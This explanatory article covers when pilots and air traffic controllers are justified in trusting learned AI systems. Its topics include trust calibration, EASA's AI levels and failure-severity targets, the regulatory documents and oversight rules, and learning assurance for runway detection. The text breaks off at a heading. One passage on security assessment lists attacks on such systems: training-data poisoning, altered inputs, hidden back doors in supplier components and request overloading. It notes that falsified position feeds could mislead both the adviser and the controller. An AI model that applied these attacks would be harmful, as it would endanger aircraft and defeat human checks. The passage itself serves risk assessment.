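# Trustworthy AI in aviation: when pilots and controllers are justified in relying on it

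## What justified trust means in a cockpit or control room

Trustworthy AI in aviation is a field of engineering, regulation and psychology concerned with when a pilot or air traffic controller may rely on software that learned its task from data. Aviation has used automation for about a century, and researchers have spent decades studying how crews trust and mistrust it. Machine learning adds software whose behaviour nobody wrote out in advance, which makes it harder to show that the software works and for users to tell when it doesn't.

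### The people and the software

Two pilots normally share the work on an airline flight. One flies the aircraft, mostly by setting targets for the autopilot, while the other monitors the instruments, handles the radio and runs the checklists. Tower controllers clear aircraft to taxi, take off and land. Along its route, an aircraft passes through a series of blocks of airspace called sectors. In each sector, an en route controller keeps aircraft apart by telling pilots to change heading, altitude or speed. Aircraft must typically stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to break both limits at once. Traffic managers work hours ahead, comparing expected traffic with what sectors and airports can handle. When a storm closes part of the airspace, they hold flights on the ground or route them around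 it.

AI is entering all of these jobs, mostly to assist people. In visual landing guidance, a model finds the runway in a camera image and works out the aircraft's position relative to it. In visual traffic detection, a model picks out other aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has completed joint projects on both with the Swiss startup Daedalean, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun alerts to come first, followed by traffic detection. For controllers, software can predict conflicts and suggest how to resolve them. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, works on AI agents for this job. Its papers include *Towards Transparent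 Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). For traffic managers, AI can forecast demand and compare plans for the day's flow. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, expects the near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

A conventional autopilot follows rules that people wrote. To hold an altitude, for example, it measures how far the aircraft is from the target altitude and how fast the aircraft is climbing or sinking, then uses a formula to calculate how to move the elevator. An engineer can trace any movement to the line of code that produced it and to the requirement that the line implements.

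A learned model has no such lines for the part that matters. Its developers choose a mathematical function f with many adjustable parameters, θ, and collect examples of inputs x (say, camera images) with the correct answers y (where the runway is). A loss function L measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer, and a training algorithm adjusts θ to minimize the average of L(f(x; θ), y) over the examples. Nobody specifies what a runway looks like, and the resulting parameters are just numbers. A small average error on the examples doesn't guarantee a correct answer for the next image, especially if it shows snow and the examples did not. According to EASA, performance therefore depends heavily on the data, engineers struggle to describe the behaviour fully through requirements, and a change in operating conditions or data quality may disrupt it. EASA's concept paper on machine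 learning (2024) covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so the software it covers does not keep learning in flight.

### A conflict-resolution adviser

A hypothetical AI system that advises en route controllers will illustrate the definitions. It is trained on recorded traffic and on the instructions that experienced controllers gave. When two aircraft in the sector are heading for a conflict, the system displays one proposal, such as "turn the northern aircraft ten degrees right". The controller may accept, change or ignore it, and then instructs the pilot by radio as usual.

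Suppose that in ordinary traffic 98 of every 100 proposals are sound, meaning that they solve the conflict without creating another. Near thunderstorms, where pilots leave their routes to avoid cloud, only 80 of every 100 are sound. These figures are invented, but learned models often perform well on average and worse in particular conditions.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

A system is trustworthy if it does its stated task well enough, within stated limits, and somebody can show this. Trust is an attitude of the person using the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), whose definition is the starting point for most of the literature on automation, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. The question of trust hardly arises when nothing is at stake, or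 when the controller already has the answer and doesn't depend on the adviser.

Reliance is behaviour, and it doesn't always match trust. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. A controller who trusts the adviser may not use it because reading the proposal takes longer than solving the conflict. Another who doubts it may accept proposal after proposal because eighteen aircraft are on frequency and there is no time to do anything else. Measuring trust by the number of accepted proposals would therefore underestimate the first controller's trust and overestimate the second's.

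Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See graph this with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are calibrated trust, points above it are over-trust, and points below it are under-trust, which they call distrust. They add two refinements that matter in practice, resolution and specificity. A person's trust has poor resolution if large differences in capability produce only small differences in it. Specificity is the degree to which trust follows a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole.

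A controller needs to know how reliable the adviser is in current conditions, not just on average. If one conflict in ten occurs near storms, about 96 in 100 of its proposals are sound overall. A controller who expects that rate all day will trust the adviser slightly too little in clear weather and far too much near storms, when a bad turn would be hardest to correct.

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does, including its record), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and for what use). A controller might trust the adviser because its proposals have been good for months, because its way of solving conflicts makes sense, or because she learned in training that its designers meant it for her kind of sector. According to Lee and See, trust based on several of these grounds tends to be stable, while trust based on only one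 can be volatile. Much of the evidence for this concerns trust between people, so applying it to machines is partly an analogy. Process is also a weaker ground for trusting learned models, because even their developers cannot work out the method from the parameters, so trust in these models depends more on their record of performance.

When people's trust in automation doesn't match its capability, they tend to rely on it too much or too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) supplied the standard names for these errors, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each from outside aviation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its automated navigation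 malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how it affects the people who work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the operator isn't always at fault.

Sceptics do not necessarily make the best operators. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. This is a single, surprising result, but it suggests that a general inclination to trust machines differs from trusting a particular machine too much.

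### When trust is justified

An operator's trust in an aviation system is justified when the system is reliable enough for the task and the trust is based on evidence of that reliability.

The first condition is needed because a controller may have excellent grounds for trusting the adviser and still be wrong. The adviser may have passed its tests, and colleagues with years of experience may recommend it, but if the tests left out storms, relying on it in one could endanger aircraft, even though nobody would blame her for trusting it.

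The second, less obvious condition is that the controller must trust the adviser because it is reliable. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and proposes testing whether a change in how well the system does its job could change the person's trust. Its example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Good models and polished interfaces often go together, since a well-funded developer may produce both, but this user would trust the model just as much if someone crippled it. Her trust is therefore unwarranted even when the model is right.

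Suppose two controllers both accept the adviser's proposals in clear weather. One trusts it because he likes the clean screen, while the other has compared several hundred proposals with his own solutions and learned where they go wrong. On an ordinary afternoon their work looks the same. But the first controller's trust is safe only until conditions change, as they always do in air traffic control. If a software update makes the adviser worse at handling climbing aircraft, or the airspace is redrawn, only the second controller has a way to notice that the proposals have become less reliable.

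Taken literally, though, the test is easy to pass, because it requires only that trust could respond to a change in the system, however long that takes. A controller who lost confidence after a year of bad proposals would pass just as well as one who noticed within the hour. For operational use, the account also needs Lee and See's specificity, which here means that the evidence has to reach the operator while there is still time to act on it.

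Jacovi and colleagues also insist that trust needs a stated object, which they call a contract, because one trusts a system to do something in particular. They imagine a classifier that is right only half the time, but whose correct answers fall in a recognisable group of cases. A user who can recognise that group may sensibly trust the classifier there and nowhere else. By the same reasoning, the adviser's 80% near storms is much less troubling if the controller can see that she is in the 80% zone than if she can't.

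Few controllers will inspect test data themselves. They will rely on engineers, instructors and regulators who have, much as passengers rely on a pilot's licence. Jacovi and colleagues count such second-hand grounds as legitimate if the evaluation is itself trustworthy, which means above all that test conditions match the conditions of use. So a large part of an operator's justification depends on work that other people did months or years earlier.

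### How much authority the AI has

EASA sorts systems, from those that only inform to those that act, into AI levels based on how much authority passes from the person to the AI. The table gives an example for each level, and those for Levels 1B to 3A are EASA's own.

| AI level | What the AI does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable | A model that cleans archived radar recordings |
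| 1A | Helps a person to take in or analyse information | Full | A predicted climb rate on a controller's display |
| 1B | Helps a person to choose an action | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot confirms or amends |
| 2A | Selects and carries out actions while the person can check and override every one | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the person, takes some decisions and reallocates tasks as events unfold | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
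| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person steps in on an alert | Limited | One drone in a fleet under a single supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | A drone flight that nobody oversees |

The conflict-resolution adviser is at Level 1B. If it selected the manoeuvre and transmitted it to the aircraft, with the controller watching and able to override, it would move to 2A. A system's level is fixed and reflects the most it can do, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. The scale also applies outside cockpits and control rooms. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) places its own tool for safety analysts at Level 1A, because experts review every scenario before it enters a certification document. EASA's 2024 guidance stopped at Level 2, and its June 2026 draft explores Level 3.

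### How bad a failure would be

The AI level describes a system's authority, but not the harm its failure could cause. A wrong radio frequency delays a pilot by a few seconds, while a misleading runway position close to the ground could kill everyone on board, and both errors might come from a Level 1 system. Aviation therefore grades failures by severity and requires the more severe ones to be rarer. A major failure condition significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload. A hazardous one greatly reduces safety margins and may kill or seriously injure a few of the people on board. A catastrophic one would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, according to the definition reproduced by Sassofia (2023), an aviation training provider.

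For large aeroplanes, the accepted ceilings are 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour for a major condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. These are averages, and *AC 25.1309 1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes a method for calculating them. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the catastrophic ceiling from an objective of less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, and dividing the objective among them gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

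A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hazardous failure would occur about nine times in the life of the fleet. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of catastrophic failures is 0.09, so most fleets of that size would never have one. This agrees with the qualitative standard in Sassofia's 2024 guide that no such failure should be expected in the whole operational life of an aircraft type.

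Engineers have traditionally applied these probabilities to hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. Conventional software doesn't wear out, and if it contains an error, the same inputs will trigger it every time. Safety assessments therefore don't give the code a failure rate, but require a degree of rigour in its development, called the assurance level. For aircraft, the development assurance level (DAL) runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B for hazardous and C for major conditions, down to E for no safety effect. Air traffic systems have a software assurance level (SWAL) from 1, the strictest, to 4. Learned models fit this scheme awkwardly, because a model with fixed parameters can run without any software error and still give wrong answers on some fraction of inputs. In 2024, EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning, which trains models on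 labelled examples, only below DAL B and SWAL 2.

No one would let an AI adviser that is wrong in one of every fifty cases separate aircraft by itself. It is tolerable only because a controller checks its proposals and there are further defences, such as onboard collision-avoidance equipment. The controller's trust therefore directly affects safety. If the adviser makes ten proposals an hour in clear weather and one in fifty is unsound, a bad proposal appears about every five hours. A controller who catches 99 in 100 of these will follow a bad one about once in 500 hours. If months of good service have relaxed her checking and she catches only 90 in 100, she will follow one about once in 50 hours, ten times as often, even though the software hasn't changed.

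## What regulators require before an AI system may be relied on

A controller cannot test the conflict-resolution adviser before her shift, so she depends on a regulator having asked its developer, called the applicant, the right questions. In Europe, EASA has set out those questions in three documents. Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) gives guidance on machine learning at AI Levels 1 and 2. A Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025), builds on it and proposes detailed specifications. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (June 2026) extends the guidance to other kinds of AI and to Level 3. All three use much the same procedure, in which the applicant describes the system, classifies it, assesses its risks and then supplies evidence in proportion to them.

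### Taking the adviser through the procedure

EASA suggests that authorities get a full description of the system before anyone discusses a route to approval. They should ask what task the system supports, which decisions it may influence, what its limits are and what it should not be used for. For the adviser, the applicant might answer that it proposes one change of heading, altitude or speed for each predicted conflict between two aircraft in an en route sector, and that a licensed controller decides what to do with the proposal. The applicant might add that the adviser is not meant for emergencies or for conflicts among three aircraft.

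The adviser is less reliable near thunderstorms, so at this first step the applicant must either declare such weather outside the system's limits or include it and justify the system's weaker performance there. Excluding storms makes the evidence easier to produce, but then someone has to notice when a storm is close enough to put the system outside its limits.

The adviser's description puts it at Level 1B, and therefore within the scope of NPA 2025-07. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the drone-regulation website 120mAGL, the proposed specifications exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in operation, hybrid AI (a mix of techniques) with a high safety impact, and AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check.

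The safety assessment comes next. 120magl describes a hazard scale from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no impact. The applicant combines each hazard's severity with its likelihood per operating hour to find the assurance level the system needs, from AL2 to AL6.

The risk from the adviser depends heavily on how many of its unsound proposals the controller catches. In clear weather, a controller who catches 99 in 100 follows a bad one about once in 500 hours. Suppose that one in twenty of the bad proposals she follows causes a loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft come too close together before anyone corrects it. That would happen once in 10,000 hours of work in a sector, or once in 1,000 hours if she caught only 90 in 100. A country with 100 sectors open around the clock would have one loss of separation every four days at the lower rate and one every ten hours at the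 higher rate. An applicant who wants to use the lower rate needs evidence that controllers catch 99 in 100, including once they are used to the system. EASA tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

The controller's check affects severity as well as frequency. Because the adviser's errors could lead to a collision, the applicant can treat them as less than catastrophic only by arguing that the controller or the onboard collision-avoidance equipment will intervene. Without a convincing argument, the adviser would fall outside the proposed specifications.

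The security assessment covers ways someone could deliberately corrupt the system. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 position paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), lists poisoning the training data, altering the inputs, hiding a back door in a supplier's component and overloading the system with requests. Altered inputs are a particular problem for the adviser if it takes aircraft positions from the same feed as the controller's display. False positions would then mislead both, and her check would probably miss the error.

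The applicant also has to assess ethics. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists objectives on privacy, unfair bias, societal and environmental impact, gaps in competence, and loss of skill. Privacy matters here because the adviser learned from the recorded instructions of real controllers. Loss of skill is also a concern, since controllers who accept proposals for years may get little practice solving conflicts themselves.

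Every applicant carries out these assessments in full, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of Issue 03's opening chapters. The other work, including learning assurance, human factors and measures against any residual risk, varies in depth with the AI level and the severity of failure. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system".

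EASA applies this principle directly to software tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on unverified output in a safety-related activity. The adviser's developer could not avoid qualification on the grounds that a controller looks at every proposal. The controller has perhaps half a minute and sees the proposed answer before she has worked out her own, so her check is neither full nor independent.

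The applicant's duties continue after approval. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on the NPA, EASA says organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Models learn offline, and each new version goes through a controlled and documented change. If an air traffic provider redraws a sector and the share of sound proposals falls, monitoring should reveal the drop, and a retrained adviser would need its own evidence before controllers used it.

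### Requirements on human factors and over-reliance

Issue 02 divides its human-factors guidance into five areas: operational explainability, human-AI teaming, the style of interaction and interface, error management, and failure management. The NPA's article on human-centred design covers similar topics. According to 120magl, it requires the system to explain its output in operation, support shared situational awareness between the person and the AI, allow them to reallocate tasks as events unfold, and help manage errors.

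Some of this matters mainly at Level 2. The practical concerns for a Level 1B adviser are more modest. A proposal shouldn't look like an instruction the controller has already given. If she accepts a proposal for the wrong pair of aircraft, she should be able to see the mistake and undo it before she speaks to the pilot. If the adviser stops working, she needs to know at once, because she could otherwise take an empty display to mean there are no conflicts.

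EASA asks for "a clear and workable human role" that provides for training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough. For example, an override button is of little use to a controller who has no time to judge when to press it.

EASA's guidance first treated over-reliance as a matter of ethics. In *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, Waller shows the agency moving it to human factors while keeping loss of skill as an ethical objective. Human factors seems the better place for it, because specialists in that field already observe operators in simulators, so an applicant can measure over-reliance and design against it. According to Waller, a related ethical objective applies only from Level 2 and requires that a system carry no risk of creating attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating its user.

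Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, deals with over-reliance. Oversight under this article is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. As quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the article covers both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". One easily foreseeable misuse is a busy controller accepting the system's proposals unchecked.

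Article 14 also requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically, which the article identifies as a particular concern for systems that give recommendations. Some of the necessary measures are built into the product, and others are the responsibility of the organisation that uses it. For example, the adviser's developer would supply a way to reject proposals, while the air traffic provider would handle training and staffing.

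However, awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because a controller who knows about it can still follow a bad proposal when she is busy. An applicant could satisfy the wording on awareness with a training module, so EASA's question about whether the human role is realistic is harder to answer.

### What the June 2026 draft adds

Issue 02 and the NPA cover models that learn from data collected beforehand. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score. A reinforcement-learning version of the adviser would train on simulated traffic, earning points for safe and efficient solutions, and might find manoeuvres that no controller had used. Its quality would depend on the simulator and the scoring rule as well as recorded data.

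The draft also covers symbolic AI. Unlike a conventional program, symbolic AI uses a reasoning engine to make its own inferences from an explicit store of facts and rules. EASA had already noticed in 2024 that aviation's safety standards were leading some applicants to return to such methods. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 also covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be.

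For Level 3, where the person is less directly involved, the draft offers two forms of oversight. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system emulates the human overseer. Both are supposed to satisfy Article 14, which requires that natural persons be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, but delegated oversight fits this requirement poorly. Having one machine supervise another may well improve safety, but it is hard to call this human oversight unless a person can still follow and correct what both machines do.

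The most consequential addition may be an allowance for "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based on the harm a system could do by failing, with no credit for the accidents it could prevent. If a runway-overrun alert would prevent six overruns in ten million landings but cause one through false alerts, a conventional assessment would concentrate on the one it caused. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft allows the required assurance level to be reduced by one step if the applicant demonstrates that the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction is not available for the most catastrophic failure conditions and cannot take the level below a set minimum. A dedicated EASA board judges each case.

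The logic is sound, because refusing a system that prevents more accidents than it causes also leads to deaths. But the benefit is hard to estimate because it depends partly on how people respond. If crews begin to brake later because they expect the alert to warn them, some of the six overruns the system was supposed to prevent will still happen. The draft lets applicants gather experience in "shadow operations", where a system runs on real data without affecting the operation. This would show how often the alerts are correct, but not how crews behave once they depend on them.

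### The legal force of these documents

As of December 2026, no general European aviation rule on AI trustworthiness directly binds the adviser's developer. EASA had planned one, called "Part AI". According to EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), the agency cancelled it in favour of detailed specifications, which it called "a soft law approach" that would allow flexibility and proportionality. The specifications in NPA 2025-07 are generic and need a second step that ties them to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

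EASA planned to take that step with a second NPA in 2026, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, an announcement carried by Avionics and Testing Innovations. When the agency listed its recent work for Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, it included the first NPA but not a second. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, lists 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks to amend. The ones relevant to the adviser include those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing.

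| Document | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Non-binding guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Generic specifications for Levels 1 and 2, covering supervised and unsupervised learning | A proposal; consultation ended in February 2026 |
| Second NPA | Links from the generic specifications to each domain's rules | Planned for 2026; absent from EASA's September list |
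| Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft guidance; consultation ended in August 2026 |
| AI Act (in force since August 2024) | High-risk AI in general | Law, but it reaches aviation mainly through Article 108 |

Applicants can still face binding demands, because a regulator may write a special condition for a product with novel features that existing rules don't cover. Through these conditions, guidance with no general legal force can matter a good deal in a particular project. EASA had already used its concept papers this way in certification projects by 2023. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* cites EASA's first concept paper as advisory material, alongside established standards for aircraft systems and software.

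Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. The Act does not impose the full set of these requirements directly on certified aviation products. They include human oversight (Article 14), risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency and accuracy. The amendment covers airworthiness, drones and air traffic management, and EASA told member states in November 2025 that it was working with the European Commission to add more domains. Without such an extension, software in other areas could fall under the general Act. AI that grades trainee pilots is a likely example, since the Act treats some uses in education as high-risk.

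The EU has since delayed the Act's high-risk duties. An amendment moved them from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay changes little for the adviser, because its obligations will come from aviation rules that EASA has yet to finish. Existing safety requirements and special conditions still apply in the meantime. The delay mainly gives EASA more time and postpones direct duties for uses that Article 108 doesn't cover.

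### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and creates no requirements. It focuses on aircraft and in-flight operations, so it would largely exclude a ground-based system that advises controllers. The FAA starts from existing aviation rules and departs from them only where they prove inadequate. It intends to begin with lower-risk applications, learn from them, and adopt industry standards where suitable. It uses issue papers on individual projects to work out what a novel system needs, and leaves broader standards for later. EASA, by contrast, has written its general framework first.

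Like EASA, the FAA finds that conventional assurance methods don't carry over easily to a system that learned its task. Its roadmap calls for different assurance methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which adapts as it operates. If the adviser changed its own parameters every night, for example, the controller would be using a version that nobody had tested, and her experience of last month's proposals would be a poorer guide to today's. EASA's proposal excludes "learning" systems for now.

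The FAA's roadmap excludes ethics, except where it affects safety. If a system that monitors pilots' health worked better for some ethnic groups than for others, the FAA would treat it as not performing its intended function for every pilot. EASA could reach the same result through its objective on unfair bias.

The FAA and EASA differ more sharply on language. The FAA wants developers to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", and says that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. EASA writes of human-AI teaming and gives a virtual co-pilot as an example of Level 2B. The FAA argues that human-like descriptions make it less clear that responsibility should rest with the designer, not the software. It also argues that they suggest to pilots that the system will fail as a person would. A tired colleague slows down or sounds unsure, but a learned model can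 give a wrong answer as quickly and neatly as a right one. The FAA's second reason is persuasive, because a pilot who expects human warning signs will trust the system at the wrong moments. The word "teaming" reflects how tasks move between person and machine at Level 2B, but it risks encouraging pilots to expect those signs.

### Black boxes and regulatory burden

Pilots' unions think Europe's framework concedes too much. The ECA and IFALPA consider AI unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if it is a black box, meaning that nobody can understand or trace its inputs, processing and decisions. They also want AI to offer pilots options and "never a fixed outcome", with the reasons and confidence level for each option. The adviser's single proposal would not meet that requirement if the unions applied it to controllers. In Halldale, the ECA cautions against any framework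 that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position would rule out much of Level 2.

EASA replies in the same article that its framework classifies systems by their authority, limits their criticality at first and bans learning in operation. The framework relies on explainability and human-centred design to ensure that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. This answers part of the objection, but it does not guarantee that anyone can trace how a neural network reached a particular answer. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls the underlying idea bounded uncertainty. Nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, so the applicant declares the conditions in which it works and shows that it performs well in them.

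The dispute is therefore about whether a system's well-tested record within stated limits can substitute for understanding how it works. Aviation has already accepted something close to that substitution. The FAA points out that the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance replaced hand-designed scenarios with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. When such a system instructs a pilot to climb, the pilot has seconds to comply and cannot retrace the calculation. But engineers can examine that system far more thoroughly than a large neural network, so the precedent doesn't settle the dispute.

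Taken literally, the unions' rule would exclude most camera-based runway and traffic detection, even where a pilot can check the result by looking out of the window. The rule is much easier to justify where the operator can't check the result independently. Some of the unions' demands are also easier to meet than a ban on black-box models suggests. For example, they want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what an operator saw at any moment, and a reliable recorder makes that possible without anyone understanding the model.

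ECA and IFALPA have good reason to object to building trust in AI "as a branding exercise". They want professionals to trust each system only as far as an accurate understanding of it supports. They also insist that labelling a system as AI should never reduce the scrutiny it receives, which conflicts with EASA's net safety benefit allowance. EASA can reply that it grants the reduction for a demonstrated safety gain, not for using AI. Even so, the system would be developed less rigorously than the severity of its failure would normally require, and the unions have reason to ask how certain the gain must be.

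Another dispute is over training AI on operational data. The unions want professionals to give collective consent before anyone uses their data this way, and to share in its commercial value. Pilots agree to flight-data monitoring on the understanding that the data will be used only for safety. If they suspected other uses, they might cooperate less, which would harm both accident prevention and future training data.

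Industry and national authorities worry more about the work involved. In Halldale, the training company CAE says applicants must complete a comprehensive risk assessment before they request authorisation, then keep it up to date throughout the system's life. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advises schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now, because higher levels could make it harder to comply with aviation rules, the AI Act and data-protection law at the same time. He says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. EASA responds that its framework lets low-risk applications advance faster and reserves the strongest measures for critical ones. Neither CAE nor Mitchell estimates the cost, so it is hard to judge whether the burden is disproportionate.

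Member states raised concerns with EASA in November 2025. Spain asked about the extra work for national authorities and the need to train inspectors. EASA replied that it was currently focusing on design, which it oversees itself, but that a wider scope might require more training later. Cyprus warned that AI was changing so quickly that the rules might be out of date by 2027. EASA said it was trying to move faster and was issuing special conditions for current technology. Special conditions can keep up with new techniques better than a general rule can, but they leave developers without a settled list of requirements at the start of a project, when they are still choosing the model and training data.

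## How a learned model is shown to do its job

Engineers can trace each line of conventional software, such as an autopilot's, to a requirement, and regulators' existing standards rely on this tracing to find errors. It reveals missing functions, where a requirement has no code, and code without a requirement, which may do something nobody asked for. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because untested lines could hide either problem.

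These checks reveal little about a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Its code is mostly general routines for multiplying and adding, which would be much the same in a network that recognised cats. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, observes that the network's neurons, weights and individual lines of code don't represent design choices that anyone can trace to a requirement. Measuring coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. A network trained without any pictures of wet runways would get the same score.

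EASA's substitute is learning assurance. The developer must show, with enough confidence for the application, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. It must also show that the model performs as required, including on new inputs (generalisation) and disturbed inputs (robustness). Most of the evidence therefore concerns the data, the training and the results.

### The W-shaped process

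Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They break requirements down on the left, build at the bottom, and test at each level on the way up the right. EASA and Daedalean extended this into a W in their first joint report on neural networks.

In the W-shaped development process, the developer first sets requirements for the learned part, gathers data and plans the training, then trains the model and verifies it. At that stage the model exists only on the developer's own computers. The developer then turns it into software for the aircraft's computer and verifies that software, the data and learning process behind it, and the requirements. Conventional standards still govern the rest of the system.

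Real projects move back and forth between the steps of the W. If the detector misses too many runways in testing, the team may need more data, a different model or a narrower statement of where the detector works.

### Defining the operational design domain

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, work through the early steps for a camera-based landing system. Their design, modelled on Daedalean's, has three stages: a network draws a box around the runway, another step finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and conventional geometry converts the corners into the aircraft's position. The first stage is critical because the system crops the image to the box, so if the box surrounds the wrong strip of tarmac, the later stages never receive the right one.

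The operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which the model is meant to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the less detailed operational domain of the whole system. A pilot would describe the operational domain in terms of mist or sunshine, but the model receives only pixels. Cappi and colleagues therefore suggest translating weather into image properties such as contrast and brightness, and justifying each translation.

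The table gives a sample ODD. The geometry and runway markings come from *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset for runway detection. The limits on visibility and sun are invented.

| Parameter | Sample limits | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | 280 to 6,000 m | Size of the runway |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | Up to 3° either side | Skew of the runway's outline |
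| Vertical path angle | 1.8° to 5.2° | Height of the outline |
| Roll | Up to 30° far out, 10° close in | Tilt |
| Runway type | Striped threshold markings | Visible pattern |
| Visibility | At least 8 km | Contrast |
| Sun elevation | At least 5° | Glare and shadows |

The effect of a pixel error depends heavily on distance. The LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide, and the example scenario has a 60-degree field of view, so a runway 45 metres wide spans about 140 pixels from 280 metres away but only 7 from 6,000 metres. An error of one pixel corresponds to about 30 centimetres at the near limit and 7 metres at the far limit. A requirement stated only in pixels would therefore be a poor guide to how accurately the system locates the aircraft.

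A narrow ODD is easier to support with evidence but makes the system less useful. Cappi and colleagues limited theirs to approaches where the aircraft could be lined up with only one runway, because a detector alone can't tell which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use. Bougacha and colleagues extended the ODD to airports with two or more runways because, they report, these handle 80% of commercial traffic. They kept the restriction to good weather, partly because some of their image sources can't show any other conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a related runway-detection study, also limits its ODD to clear daylight. A detector approved on such evidence could not be used at night or in fog, when crews would most like help finding the runway.

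### Deriving requirements for the data

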